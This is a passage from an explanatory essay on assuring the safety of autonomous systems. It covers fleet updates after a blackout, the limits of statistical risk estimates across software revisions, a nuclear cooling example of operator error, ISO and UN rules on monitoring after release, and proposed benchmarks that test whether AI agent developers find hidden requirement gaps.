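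Waymo responded to the blackout in a similar way. According to Smart Cities Dive, the company told its cars to pull over and park, and later began updating its whole fleet with more context about regional power cuts.

Revising a program can narrow either gap, depending on the diagnosis, but often only after something has gone wrong. It also takes up the time of the people who have the authority to decide what counts as acceptable. Old repairs can become a problem too. If engineers double a waiting time because an outside service is slow, someone has to remember to shorten it once the service improves. The rule-based expert systems of earlier decades became inconsistent and expensive to maintain as they accumulated such rules.

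Frequent revision also makes the statistical test harder to apply. Engineers can count three million kilometres driven by one version towards the next only if they can show that the changes didn't affect the risk. Betschinske and colleagues found no established method for adjusting estimates from earlier systems when the probabilities depend on the system. Amazon's update before the Pendleton crashes is a reminder that an update may narrow a known gap and still leave engineers less sure of the overall risk.

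### Operators as part of the system

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that many software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, and that safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators. *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2003) cites her 1995 book *Safeware* to support the claims that most severe failures trace back to defective requirements and that many come from designs that cannot cope with errors by people, devices and software.

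One example is the emergency cooling of a nuclear power plant. The software should inject water when the pressure in the cooling system falls too low, except during a normal start-up or cool-down. It can't detect those phases, so an operator presses a "block" button when one begins and a "reset" button when it ends. The software can follow this specification and still fail to cool the reactor if the operator presses "block" at the wrong time or forgets to press "reset".

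Van Lamsweerde and Letier change the design instead of blaming the operator. The plant can't be in a normal start-up or cool-down above a certain pressure, so their software ignores the block button above that pressure and cancels any earlier block once the pressure exceeds it. This guards against some mistakes, but an operator who presses "block" in an emergency, after the pressure has already dropped, can still prevent the injection.

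They look for such problems by negating each assumption and asking what could make the negation true. They can formally test whether the resulting list is complete, but only relative to what the engineers know about the plant. This supports the sceptics' fourth step. Leveson's view also complicates operating limits, because people can break them. Engineers have to consider foreseeable misuse, which according to ISO includes a driver switching on a system outside its limits or falling asleep while supposed to be supervising it.

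### Evidence that could change minds

Accident records cannot refute the claim that certainty is impossible in an open world, but the practical dispute over bounded use is easier to test. Supporters should become less confident if systems that passed their tests caused harm more often than predicted while operating within their limits, or if monitors regularly failed to detect when systems had left those limits. Sceptics should become more confident in advance testing if systems in busy, changing places caused harm no more often than predicted for years, through many updates, and new kinds of failure became rarer.

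Manufacturers are starting to collect some of this evidence. ISO 21448 calls for monitoring in use, which can include checking the risk estimate made at release. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require audited safety management, credible tests, and continuous monitoring and reporting after release. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft also required manufacturers to define each system's operating limits and use reported incidents to refine their account of its hazards.

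AI agents would need a different kind of test, because many of their failures have no agreed definition until someone objects to them. Krentsel and colleagues propose benchmarks that hide omissions in the requirements, changes in the world and faults in the tests, and measure how many of these a development team finds and at what cost. They expect more capable agents to find the common gaps themselves, leaving rarer ones that would cost more to discover. If that cost fell as agents improved, it would be evidence against their view.
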